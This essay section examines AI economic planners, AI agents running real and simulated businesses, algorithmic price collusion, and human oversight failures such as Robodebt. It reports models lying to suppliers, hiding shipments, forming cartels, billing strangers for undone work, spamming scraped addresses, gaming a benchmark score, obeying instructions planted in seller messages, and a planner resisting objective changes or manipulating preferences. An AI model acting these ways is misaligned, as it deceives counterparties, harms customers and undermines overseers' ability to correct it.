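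This approach suits a planner that people don't directly control, because nobody has to approve its individual decisions. But people must be able to change its objective often, and the planner must not obstruct them. If Omohundro is right that advanced systems tend to protect their objectives, the planner will have a reason to obstruct these changes.

### Two experiments with a planner's objective

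Around 2020, two groups of researchers trained AI systems to redistribute money. One group wrote the objective, and the other took it from people's votes.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulated a small economy in which four or ten AI agents gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses. Some agents earned more per house than others. A planner set income tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years, and the simulation shared the revenue equally among the agents. The planner could observe the agents' trades but not their skills. Through trial and error, the agents learned to raise their after-tax income without working too hard, while the planner learned to raise social welfare.

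The researchers tried two measures of welfare. One averaged the agents' utilities, with more weight on those who earned less, and the other multiplied equality by productivity. They compared the planner's taxes with those set by economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known formula. In a simpler economy, where each agent decided only how much to work, the planner learned nearly the same taxes as the formula. In the main four-agent world, it beat the formula by 8 per cent on the first measure and 12 per cent on the second. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent.

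The planner did better partly because Saez's formula ignores how taxpayers affect one another. When the tax on the most skilled builder rose, that builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the poorest agents earned less even though they didn't pay the tax. The planner still did better than the formula even though the agents learned to shift income between years to reduce their tax.

It set strange taxes, with the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and low rates just below and just above that range. Zheng and colleagues could not intuitively explain why these taxes worked. The choice of welfare formula also affected which of the older systems looked better. Saez's taxes always beat a version of the American federal income tax on the first measure, but often lost to it on the second.

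Zheng and colleagues said that their results weren't ready for real policy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), presented its own simulation as a proof of concept and also did not endorse using the policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds much the same limits. The planner's advantage depends on the welfare formula and on people not doing things that the simulation leaves out, such as emigrating, working for cash or voting the government out.

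Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, avoided writing a welfare formula. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, had 4,776 people play a game for real money in groups of four. In each round, players received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a "referee" divided it among them. One player always received 10 coins a round, while the other three each received between 2 and 10, depending on the group.

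The researchers first trained simulated players to act and vote like people. They then trained an AI referee to win as many of those simulated votes as possible. Finally, real players tried the AI's scheme and a rival for ten rounds each, and voted for the one they wanted to play again:

| Rival scheme | Votes for the AI's scheme |
| --- | --- |
| Equal shares for everyone | 66% |
| Shares in proportion to the coins contributed | 61% |
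| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 55% |
| A scheme trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57% |
| Human referees, paid for each vote they won | 63% |

The winning scheme rewarded people for giving a large fraction of what they had, and returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. In the most unequal groups, it won only 47 per cent of the vote against the third rival, a shortfall that could be due to chance. Simply favouring the majority fails, as the scheme trained on self-interested players shows. In unequal groups, that scheme paid mainly the three poorer players, so the richest one stopped contributing and everybody lost.

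Voting lets people judge a result they might not know how to describe in a formula. But a vote counts a slight preference as much as a desperate one, so a planner could win by giving most people a little while badly harming a few. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest building in protection for minorities. Each player also had only two options, so Arrow's circle, which needs three, couldn't arise in any single vote. A planner that compared thousands of schemes this way might never find one that beat all the others. And the players had tried both schemes before they voted, whereas nobody can live a whole life under each of two economies and then choose. Koster and colleagues say their results don't support "AI government", and they would leave elected representatives to put policies into practice.

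### A planner that can change what people want

Both experiments scored the planner on preferences it could not change. A planner for the whole economy would help form those preferences. For example, children who grow up with cheap trains and expensive cars may never want to drive.

Suppose a planner's score is the share of people's wants that it satisfies. People want 100 units of goods and get 60, a score of 60 per cent. The planner could produce 10 more units and score 70 per cent, or it could persuade people to want only 75 units and score 80 per cent without producing anything more. If persuasion also costs less than production, a planner trying to maximise its score would choose persuasion. Russell fears that social media algorithms already do something similar to their users. A planner would have more ways to influence people, because it would control prices, jobs and the supply of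 goods as well as what people see.

Parson worries about less deliberate changes. He thinks going from correcting for pollution to rewarding people for being docile or obedient could be "a small step, easy to stumble over". He also says a planner that only recommended products might slowly weaken people's ability to decide for themselves.

Every price affects people's habits, so the builders can't forbid the planner to influence preferences. They could score it by what people wanted when it started, but then it would get no credit for a product like the Walkman, which people came to want partly by seeing it. If they scored it by what people want afterwards, it would get credit for satisfying wishes it had created. A better rule might count only the changes in preferences that people would approve of if they understood how their wishes had changed. But the planner could influence their approval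 too, and if it ran the whole world economy, everyone the builders could ask would be under its influence.

This also weakens the remedy of revising the planner's goal, which depends on people noticing that free time has become scarce and adding it. After a generation of long hours, they might no longer miss free time.

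## What machines have done when given economic decisions

The simulated tax planner and the AI referee only had to divide up coins or tax revenue under rules that never changed. Since 2025, researchers have also given AI systems real money to run businesses. None of these tests comes close to planning an economy, but they show how machines pursue an economic objective when nobody approves each decision.

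### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The newest results come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems by putting them in charge of businesses. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each invented and ran five online businesses, competing to make the most profit. Under the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email. It had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and sell something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. It couldn't send unsolicited messages, and people were not supposed to help it.

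The businesses opened on 30 November 2026, and 77 hours later all fifteen had lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and applied the delivery rule so literally that it turned away people who wanted to pay. Three days gives an advertisement little time to pay for itself, so a model can get the best score by hardly advertising, though an owner who wanted a working business would not consider that a success.

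Fable was the only model that made steady sales, mostly of energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but it spent about $2.45 for every dollar it took in. Its funeral business had the highest revenue of the fifteen businesses and also the largest loss, $503.

Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so the losses are weak evidence of how these models would run an established company. A fairer comparison is the share of people who bought something after clicking on an advertisement, which was 1.7 per cent for Fable and about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people.

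Three months earlier, another start-up had run a similar test with far fewer rules. It gave seven models $300 each and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the models earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. The company voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Andon's ban on unsolicited messages would have prohibited most of this, but a person had to anticipate the problem and write the rule. The two tests also used different models, which may explain some of the improvement.

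### A lenient boss

Andon Labs has also run a real shop in San Francisco since April 2026. Its manager is Luna, an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run the business and manage its human staff.

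After four months Luna had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. It had approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop. Employees were late 27 times, and Luna always replied with something like "no worries". It also posted one employee's salary in a public channel. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written the lateness policy itself but had to be reminded that it existed.

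The loss is weak evidence of incompetence, because new shops often lose money and the founders never expected this one to be lucrative. Luna's leniency is more informative, because Luna was told to make a profit, and a manager who cared only about profit would not have let the shop close so that everyone could have the day off. Unlike the single-minded planners imagined in arguments about AI, a real model also has habits from its training, and these may be stronger than its instructions.

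People still have direct control of the shop. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Andon Labs employs and pays the staff, and steps in when necessary. The staff also make up for some of Luna's failings. One of them told *The New York Times* that she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. The shop's results therefore reflect the work of both Luna and the staff, and Luna would probably do worse alone.

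Luna is already better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025 during the first phase of *Project Vend*. Claude lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Newer models and better tools made the shop profitable in a second phase later that year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, though it still had trouble with the law and with customers who manipulated it.

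### A simulated year of selling drinks

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, because testing in real shops is slow and expensive. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. The model is told that nobody will help it and that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

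By September 2026, the best model was GPT-6 Astra, which finished with $15,515 on average. Earlier in the year, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with just over $8,000. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times Astra's result. Andon's trend line for the best models rises by $822 a month, and at that rate they would need almost five more years to reach $63,000. Linear trends rarely hold for that long, and AI progress has often been faster than expected.

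Some models also lied to make money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its written reasoning showed that it made the figure up. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79, then told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another run, it claimed to have a discount that its supplier had refused to give, and a new supplier matched it. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote itself a note to hide duplicate shipments.

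GPT-6 Astra made more money than any of the other models without ever lying, so the objective didn't require dishonesty, even though it didn't penalize it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that models misbehave when their training has rewarded it, and justify it to themselves.

A version called the Arena puts machines run by several models at the same location and lets the models email one another. In a test reported in August, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle. According to Inc. Russia, Sol cut its price to $2.14 once the others agreed. Claude Opus 5 sold no water that night, so it matched that price. Sol then asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games and broke 11 agreements with its rivals. Its successor,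 Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, which suggests that developers can train this behaviour away, at least in a test.

Models can often tell that they are in a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in a simulated vending-machine test in November. The model remembered the paper that describes the test. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap, and it placed such small orders that it never got wholesale prices. Lies told in a simulation may overstate how dishonest models would be in a real shop, just as a person who cheats in a board game may be honest in business. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, answers that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that models do. Simulations could also understate dishonesty, if a model behaves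 well because it suspects someone is watching.

### Markets with machines on both sides

A planner would have to deal with millions of AI agents that buy and sell on people's behalf. Anthropic's *Project Deal* let Claude agents trade employees' belongings in an office marketplace. The agents made offers and closed deals without asking the employees, and the goods actually changed hands in one of four parallel runs. Agents can evidently handle simple trades on their own, at least among colleagues, who have little reason to cheat one another.

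Microsoft researchers built a harsher test in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where 100 customer agents ordered meals or home repairs from 300 business agents. They measured each purchase's worth to the customer, minus its price. Most of the models strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as offering something better. Some also paid businesses that planted misleading instructions in their messages. The models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may shop more carefully. But if buyers' agents share a habit of taking the first offer, sellers will adapt by competing on speed more than quality.

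### Programs that learned to keep prices high

The vending models agreed on their price floors by email. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that much simpler programs can keep prices high without exchanging messages.

In one simulation, two firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make. In each round, a program for each firm chose one of 15 prices. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist would charge about 1.92. Each program's only objective was its own firm's long-run profit, and it received no information about demand or its rival's aims.

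Each program used Q-learning. It kept a table of how much profit it could expect from each price it might charge, given the two prices in the last round. With 15 prices, that makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. After every round it updated one of them. In the main experiment, the rule was:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round)

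At first the programs chose many prices at random, but later they nearly always chose the price with the highest estimate. By the end, their profits were about 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

An invented example shows why. Two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day if both charge a high price and $600 if both charge a low one. A station that undercuts the other earns $1,400 that day. If the other never responds, undercutting pays every day. But if the other responds by charging the low price for the next five days, the station that undercut gains $400 once and then loses $2,000. After enough repetitions, a pricing program will estimate that undercutting earns less overall, so it will keep its price high.

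Calvano and colleagues checked this by forcing one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both then returned to the old level over the next few rounds. The programs had learned to punish rivals without being programmed to do so. They learned it because it raised profits, just as the mine planner raised its orders because that brought deliveries back to the target.

This is the clearest real example of programs causing harm without aiming to. Customers pay too much, though no manager decided to cheat them and neither program had any goal besides the profit its owner asked for. The law is hard to apply because competition authorities usually have to find an agreement between firms, and these firms made none.

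The simulation made collusion easier than it would be in most markets, because demand was stable and there were only two firms. With four firms, the profit gain fell from 85 to 56 per cent. The programs also took 850,000 rounds on average to stabilise. A firm that changed its price once a day would need more than 2,300 years to complete that many rounds, though it could train its program in a simulation first.

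Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations around 2017, and Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied its effect on profit margins in a working paper first published in 2020. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted the software but didn't change if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, as you would expect if the programs needed time to learn. Stations with no competitor nearby gained nothing, so the software wasn't simply better at finding the most profitable price.

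Stations don't announce that they use such software, so the economists inferred it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices, and they will have misclassified some stations. They also couldn't inspect the programs, so the case that the programs learned to collude rests on the pattern of margins.

Language models need far less practice to reach high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put GPT-4 in a market like Calvano's, and it reached high prices within a few hundred rounds. They compared two prompts that both asked for long-run profit, and prices were lower with the one that mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. A company could therefore cause its software to collude through a harmless-looking choice of wording.

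A planner like Parson's Pigovian Max could correct such prices if it detected them. But its corrections would change the profits of programs that learn from those profits, so the programs could also learn how the corrections work.

### Planning inside large firms

Companies have let computers plan their operations for decades. In the 1980s, the American bakery chain Mrs. Fields ran hundreds of cookie shops with software written at its headquarters in Utah. Each morning a manager entered what kind of day it was. The program predicted hourly sales, listed how many batches to mix and when, and revised the plan as sales came in. The manager was still in the shop and could notice things that weren't in the program's data. The software planned batches well, but it couldn't stop the owners from expanding too fast, and lenders took over most of the company in 1993.

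Walmart works on a much larger scale, with revenue of about $681 billion in its 2025 financial year. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think Walmart can now use its data to find even half-empty lorry journeys and surplus stock, which Hayek expected only people on the spot to know about. Central control also simplifies communication. If 4,000 stores coordinated directly with one another, they would need nearly 16 million one-way links, but headquarters needs only one link to each store.

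Headquarters can also enforce its decisions more easily than a store can, because it can cut a store off from the whole network, while another store can only withhold its own goods. This is an ordinary business advantage in a chain of shops, but if the network were the world economy, headquarters could ruin anyone by cutting them off.

Some socialists see Walmart as proof that planning works. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) that the company is a planned economy larger than those of many countries. They contrast it with Sears, a rival that filed for bankruptcy in 2018 after its chairman had split it into competing divisions. The comparison is fair evidence that planning can beat an internal market for some kinds of work, though it is weakened by the fact that Sears was already in decline.

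Walmart is much weaker evidence about planning a whole economy. It can look up what steel shelves, diesel and warehouse workers cost, because other buyers are bidding for them. It doesn't have to work out whether the steel would be more useful in a bridge. The economist Murray Rothbard argued in the 1960s that a firm which grew until it owned the whole economy would lose these outside prices and run into the problem that Mises described.

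Walmart learns that it has stocked the wrong coats when customers go to another shop. A planner for the world economy would not have that check, because customers would have no other shop to go to.

### Twenty minutes in May 2010

In financial markets, machines already make very large economic decisions faster than anyone can review them. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The SEC and the CFTC, the two main financial regulators in the United States, published their findings that September.

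Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly tried to resell them. At one point they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold, because they were mostly trading the same contracts among themselves. The selling program counted this reselling as volume. It would aim to sell 900 contracts if 10,000 changed hands in a minute, and 3,600 if reselling raised the volume to 40,000, even though no new buyer had arrived.

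It sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes and the whole order in about 20. Earlier that year, the same company had taken more than five hours to make a similar sale, using people as well as programs and taking price and time into account.

As buyers withdrew, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index was at one point down about 9 per cent on the day. At 2:45 and 28 seconds, the futures exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and by three o'clock most prices were close to where they had been. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

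People still argue about the cause. The futures exchange objected that the fund's order was a small part of the day's trading. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing large orders he meant to cancel, and American authorities said he had contributed to the crash. But most of the programs were doing what their owners had built them to do, and the damage came from how they reacted to one another.

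Regulators responded with more circuit breakers, which are rules that stop trading automatically when prices move too far. The American stock market now pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent it closes for the day. Separate rules pause individual shares. A pause gives people time to check whether anything has happened to explain the price move, and breaks the loop in which one program's sales trigger another's.

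Circuit breakers can cause trouble too. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 trading pauses in American shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what anything was worth. China introduced a breaker for its whole market in January 2016 and dropped it after four days, because investors rushed to sell before it halted trading.

A stock exchange is also unusually easy to pause. Nobody goes hungry if share trading stops for 15 minutes, but a planner that schedules food deliveries and power stations couldn't stop for long. Share prices recovered in 2010 partly because investors made their own estimates of what companies were worth and bought when prices fell far below them. If a single planner set every price, no one outside it could do the same.

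### From a shop to an economy

Machines have planned best when the decision was narrow and feedback came quickly, as with a petrol price or a batch of cookies. Models that had to combine many kinds of decision forgot their own policies or overspent. Models have improved so much since 2025 that these failures are poor evidence of what they will be able to do in a few years.

I expect the side effects to last longer. The German pricing software and the fund's selling program did harm by succeeding at their tasks, so making them more capable would not have helped. Both served private goals, though, and a planner with a good measure of welfare would count overcharging drivers as a loss.

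No experiment has tested such a planner outside a simulation or a game. No one has tried one on an economy even the size of a town, where it would have to set prices it couldn't look up elsewhere and handle the reactions of everyone who pays them.

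## Whether people can oversee a planner they cannot match

People would need to watch a planner that ran the whole economy, and researchers have measured how well people watch much simpler machines. Overseers sometimes accept a machine's wrong advice (automation bias) and sometimes reject its correct advice (algorithm aversion).

### How well people check machines

Researchers can measure automation bias by letting a person decide alone, then showing her the machine's answer and counting how often she switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, credits this measure to a 2012 review.

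*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with members of the public. Participants made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. People followed wrong advice 9.0 per cent of the time in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice.

The experiment counted automation bias only when people followed wrong advice. An overseer can also miss a problem because the machine does not report it, as when Asimov's Eastern Machine failed to warn Rama Vrasayana about the rival plant.

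The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions attributed to AI when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI favourably. Correcting a planner would take far more work than correcting a label, because an official who rejected one price would have to propose another and work out how it would affect other prices.

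Experts seem less likely to defer too much to an AI when they work on tasks from their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected this automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had hired online workers to judge things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias had used experts on tasks from their own field. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which even dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

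In experiments like these, the researchers know the right answer, and a careful participant has some chance of finding it alone. People would build a planner because it could find answers that they couldn't. An official checking the planner's tax on fertiliser would have no answer of her own to compare with it, so she could only decide whether to trust it. The experiments with dermatologists and cadets probably overstate how well she would do.

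### Green's objection and the replies to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. He also thought the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe to adopt. An agency can cite the person who checks the results as a safeguard, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

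Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the job and that evidence supports any human check the agency proposes. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case.

One reply is that the overseers in failed schemes had badly designed jobs. Green himself says in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) that overseers often have to review many cases on a tight schedule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats this as an organisational problem. Overseers should know that they may override the machine, train on cases where it is wrong, and see how confident it is before they decide. Overriding it also shouldn't hurt their careers, as it can if managers judge them by how many cases they complete.

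Green could accept most of this, since a well-designed check might pass his test. The disagreement is over whether a government should assume human oversight works until it fails, or demand evidence first. The experiments support demanding evidence. But Green's public review happens before adoption, so it would cover a planner's design but not the prices it set five years later. The reviewers would also be human, though they would have months to think instead of minutes.

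*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people who approve each decision ("in the loop") from people who set objectives and review overall performance ("over the loop"). If a planner ran the economy without direct human control, people would only be over the loop. Experiments mostly test people in the loop, so the better evidence comes from governments that let a system run and were responsible for noticing if it went wrong.

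### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government approved a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. A royal commission reported on it in July 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

The software took a person's annual wages from tax records, divided them equally among the fortnights of the year or of the employment period given by the employer, and compared the result with what the person had declared. Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $13,000 in total, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. If her employer had given the whole year as her employment period, the software would count her as earning $500 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she had truthfully declared no wages, and calculate that she owed money.

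She could avoid the debt by proving what she had really earned, perhaps five years earlier. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. If she didn't reply, the system imposed the debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

The department had compared tax and welfare records for years, but its officers used to investigate the mismatches themselves, at a rate of about 20,000 a year. From September 2016 the new system sent 20,000 notices a week. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. By late January 2017 averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those the online system had dealt with.

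Plenty of people had the authority to stop this. Cabinet could have refused to approve it, but the proposal ministers saw didn't mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary. Lawyers at a second department, Social Services, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that an official at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services about averaging while the proposal was being prepared.

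The same investigation cleared Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. It was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, and he relied on his departments' assurances, as ministers were expected to. Clearing him may have been fair, but a minister who can't examine 51 proposals can't examine a plan for an economy either.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme in 2017 after newspapers had filled with stories of false debts. Social Services eventually gave him the 2014 legal advice, with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. He reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available, and ministers then used his report to answer their critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled him. (It referred neither official for prosecution,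 because it lacked enough admissible evidence.)

Members of an appeals tribunal did understand the problem. They cancelled debts because an average couldn't prove what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those people's debts but kept averaging everyone else's wages. It could do this more easily because nobody published the tribunal's first-level decisions. In 2018 outside solicitors drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but the government never had the draft finalised. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes staff who felt silenced when they raised concerns, some of whom left the public service.

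Two lawsuits in 2019 finally led the government to ask the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, who said that averages alone couldn't establish a debt. The government stopped relying on them that November. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.75 billion in debts.

The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same wages twice because it failed to match an employer's name. But the main error was a division that officials had chosen and anyone could have checked by hand. A more capable program with the same instructions would have sent the same demands. The institutions were to blame for choosing an unlawful rule, making people disprove the results, and hiding the legal problem from those who could have acted on it.

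### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2012 the Dutch tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they made mistakes on their childcare benefit forms or paid too little of their share of the fees, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). It stopped their benefits without giving reasons and demanded back what they had already received. A parliamentary inquiry found that around 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and that some parents lost their jobs, went bankrupt or divorced, according to Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021).

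Software was more at fault here than in Australia. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that a self-learning program had scored applications for risk and counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials received the highest-scoring cases with no explanation of why the program had selected them. The system therefore had the human reviewer that many oversight policies call for, but the reviewer knew too little to disagree with it.

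The program helped decide whom to suspect, but much of the financial ruin came from a rule under which a family could lose its whole benefit over any error. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, gave the example of a family that has to repay €10,000 because it can't account for €10. According to DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), he said the law didn't oblige the tax office to do this, so the courts hadn't needed to approve it. A perfectly fair program would only have changed which families were treated this way.

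The inquiry blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The National Ombudsman published a damning report in 2017, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, kept the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021.

Verfassungsblog's *Grinding the Orange Axe* (2021), a legal commentary, lists weak parliamentary scrutiny and poor information flow within the bureaucracy among the causes. A second inquiry added that digitisation and staff cuts had left people with less help filling out their forms, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). The Venice Commission (2021), which advises European countries on constitutional law, called the failings serious and systemic but thought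 the rule of law had eventually worked.

Neither system was cleverer than the people in charge of it. Oversight failed because information didn't reach the people who could use it, and because each institution was reassured by another's approval. A planner that nobody could understand would make both problems worse.

A supporter of planning could draw the opposite lesson, since it was people who hid the legal advice and refused to see that the punishment was out of proportion. A machine that pursued only public welfare would have no reason to do either. But the same institutions would have to build the machine and choose its objective, and a planner told to save $1.7 billion, the amount Australia expected from its package of welfare measures, might also use averaging. The Australian and Dutch systems ended because a court or a government could still reverse their decisions. If nobody could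 reverse a planner's decisions, a harmful system could not be ended this way.

### Limits set in advance

Nobody could approve every decision of a planner that revised millions of prices a day, but people could restrict what it was allowed to do. They could start by setting the four parameters of Parson's objective, such as its aversion to inequality. Parties could campaign on values for these parameters, and a legislature could write the chosen values into law and revise them periodically.

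Voting on parameters would prevent the planner's builders from imposing their own values on everyone, at least openly. It would also be hard to do small favours through the parameters, since no setting for equality helps just one fertiliser company. But voting fails when the problem isn't in the parameters. For example, Australians could have voted on how strictly to recover overpayments, but that would not have changed the assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight.

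A law could also limit how far the planner may move any price each month, which would force it to phase in large changes. Under a 2 per cent limit, a sudden mistake would do little damage before someone noticed, for the same reason that circuit breakers help a stock exchange. But a price that rose by the maximum every month would go up 27 per cent in a year and double in just under three years. The limit would only slow a persistent error, so people would have to use the extra time to find it.

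A limit on price changes would also be harmful in an emergency. If a drought halved the harvest, a planner that could raise the price of grain by only 2 per cent would have to ration it or let the shops run out. An exception for emergencies would solve this, but somebody would have to declare one, and the planner would probably have the best data on whether one existed. A limit on each price also doesn't limit the total effect on a person. A farmer could face small increases in the prices of fuel, seed, fertiliser and animal feed all at once.

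The planner's authority could also lapse after, say, five years unless voters renewed it. Robodebt survived partly because stopping it required someone to act. With an expiry date, the scheme ends if nobody acts, and its supporters have to make the case for continuing. Catalini and colleagues treat keeping AI aligned with people's intentions as continuous maintenance, because a fixed amount of human oversight becomes inadequate as the systems take on more. This is another argument for regular renewal, since a single approval at the start would become less adequate each year.

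Expiry dates have a mixed record. In the Patriot Act of 2001, the US Congress put time limits on many of the government's new surveillance powers. It made most of those powers permanent in 2006, then kept extending others until March 2020, when three lapsed. Lawmakers find it hard to let something expire if agencies have come to depend on it, and a country would depend far more on its planner than on these surveillance powers. The planner might also arrange for good results just before voters decide whether to renew it, as governments do before elections. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, simply because renewal would help it achieve its objective.

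### Appeals and audits

Parson says people should be able to get an explanation of a planner's decision, an independent review, and a correction or compensation if the decision was wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended similar safeguards for automated government decisions. It called for a clear route to appeal, explanations in plain language, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also proposed a body with the power to audit such systems for errors, bias and ease of use.

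An appeal protects a person whose circumstances the planner got wrong, and it brings in information the planner may lack. But it usually fixes only one case. Australian tribunal members repeatedly ruled correctly on averaging, and the department obeyed each ruling without changing the system. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that officials identify rulings with wider importance, bring them to senior managers and publish the most significant ones.

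An appeal is worth even less if the reviewer can't decide the case. In an opinion piece, The New Daily (2026) complains that reviewers of newer automated assessments in Australia can only order a fresh one, which the same system then carries out. The article also says the government, more than two years after the Royal Commission reported, had set up neither the audit body nor a consistent legal framework for automation.

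Auditors look for patterns that no single appeal would reveal. But they depend on the information they are given, as the Ombudsman found, and the Royal Commission wanted officials to have a legal duty to help him. That duty wouldn't help an auditor who had all of a planner's data but couldn't understand it.

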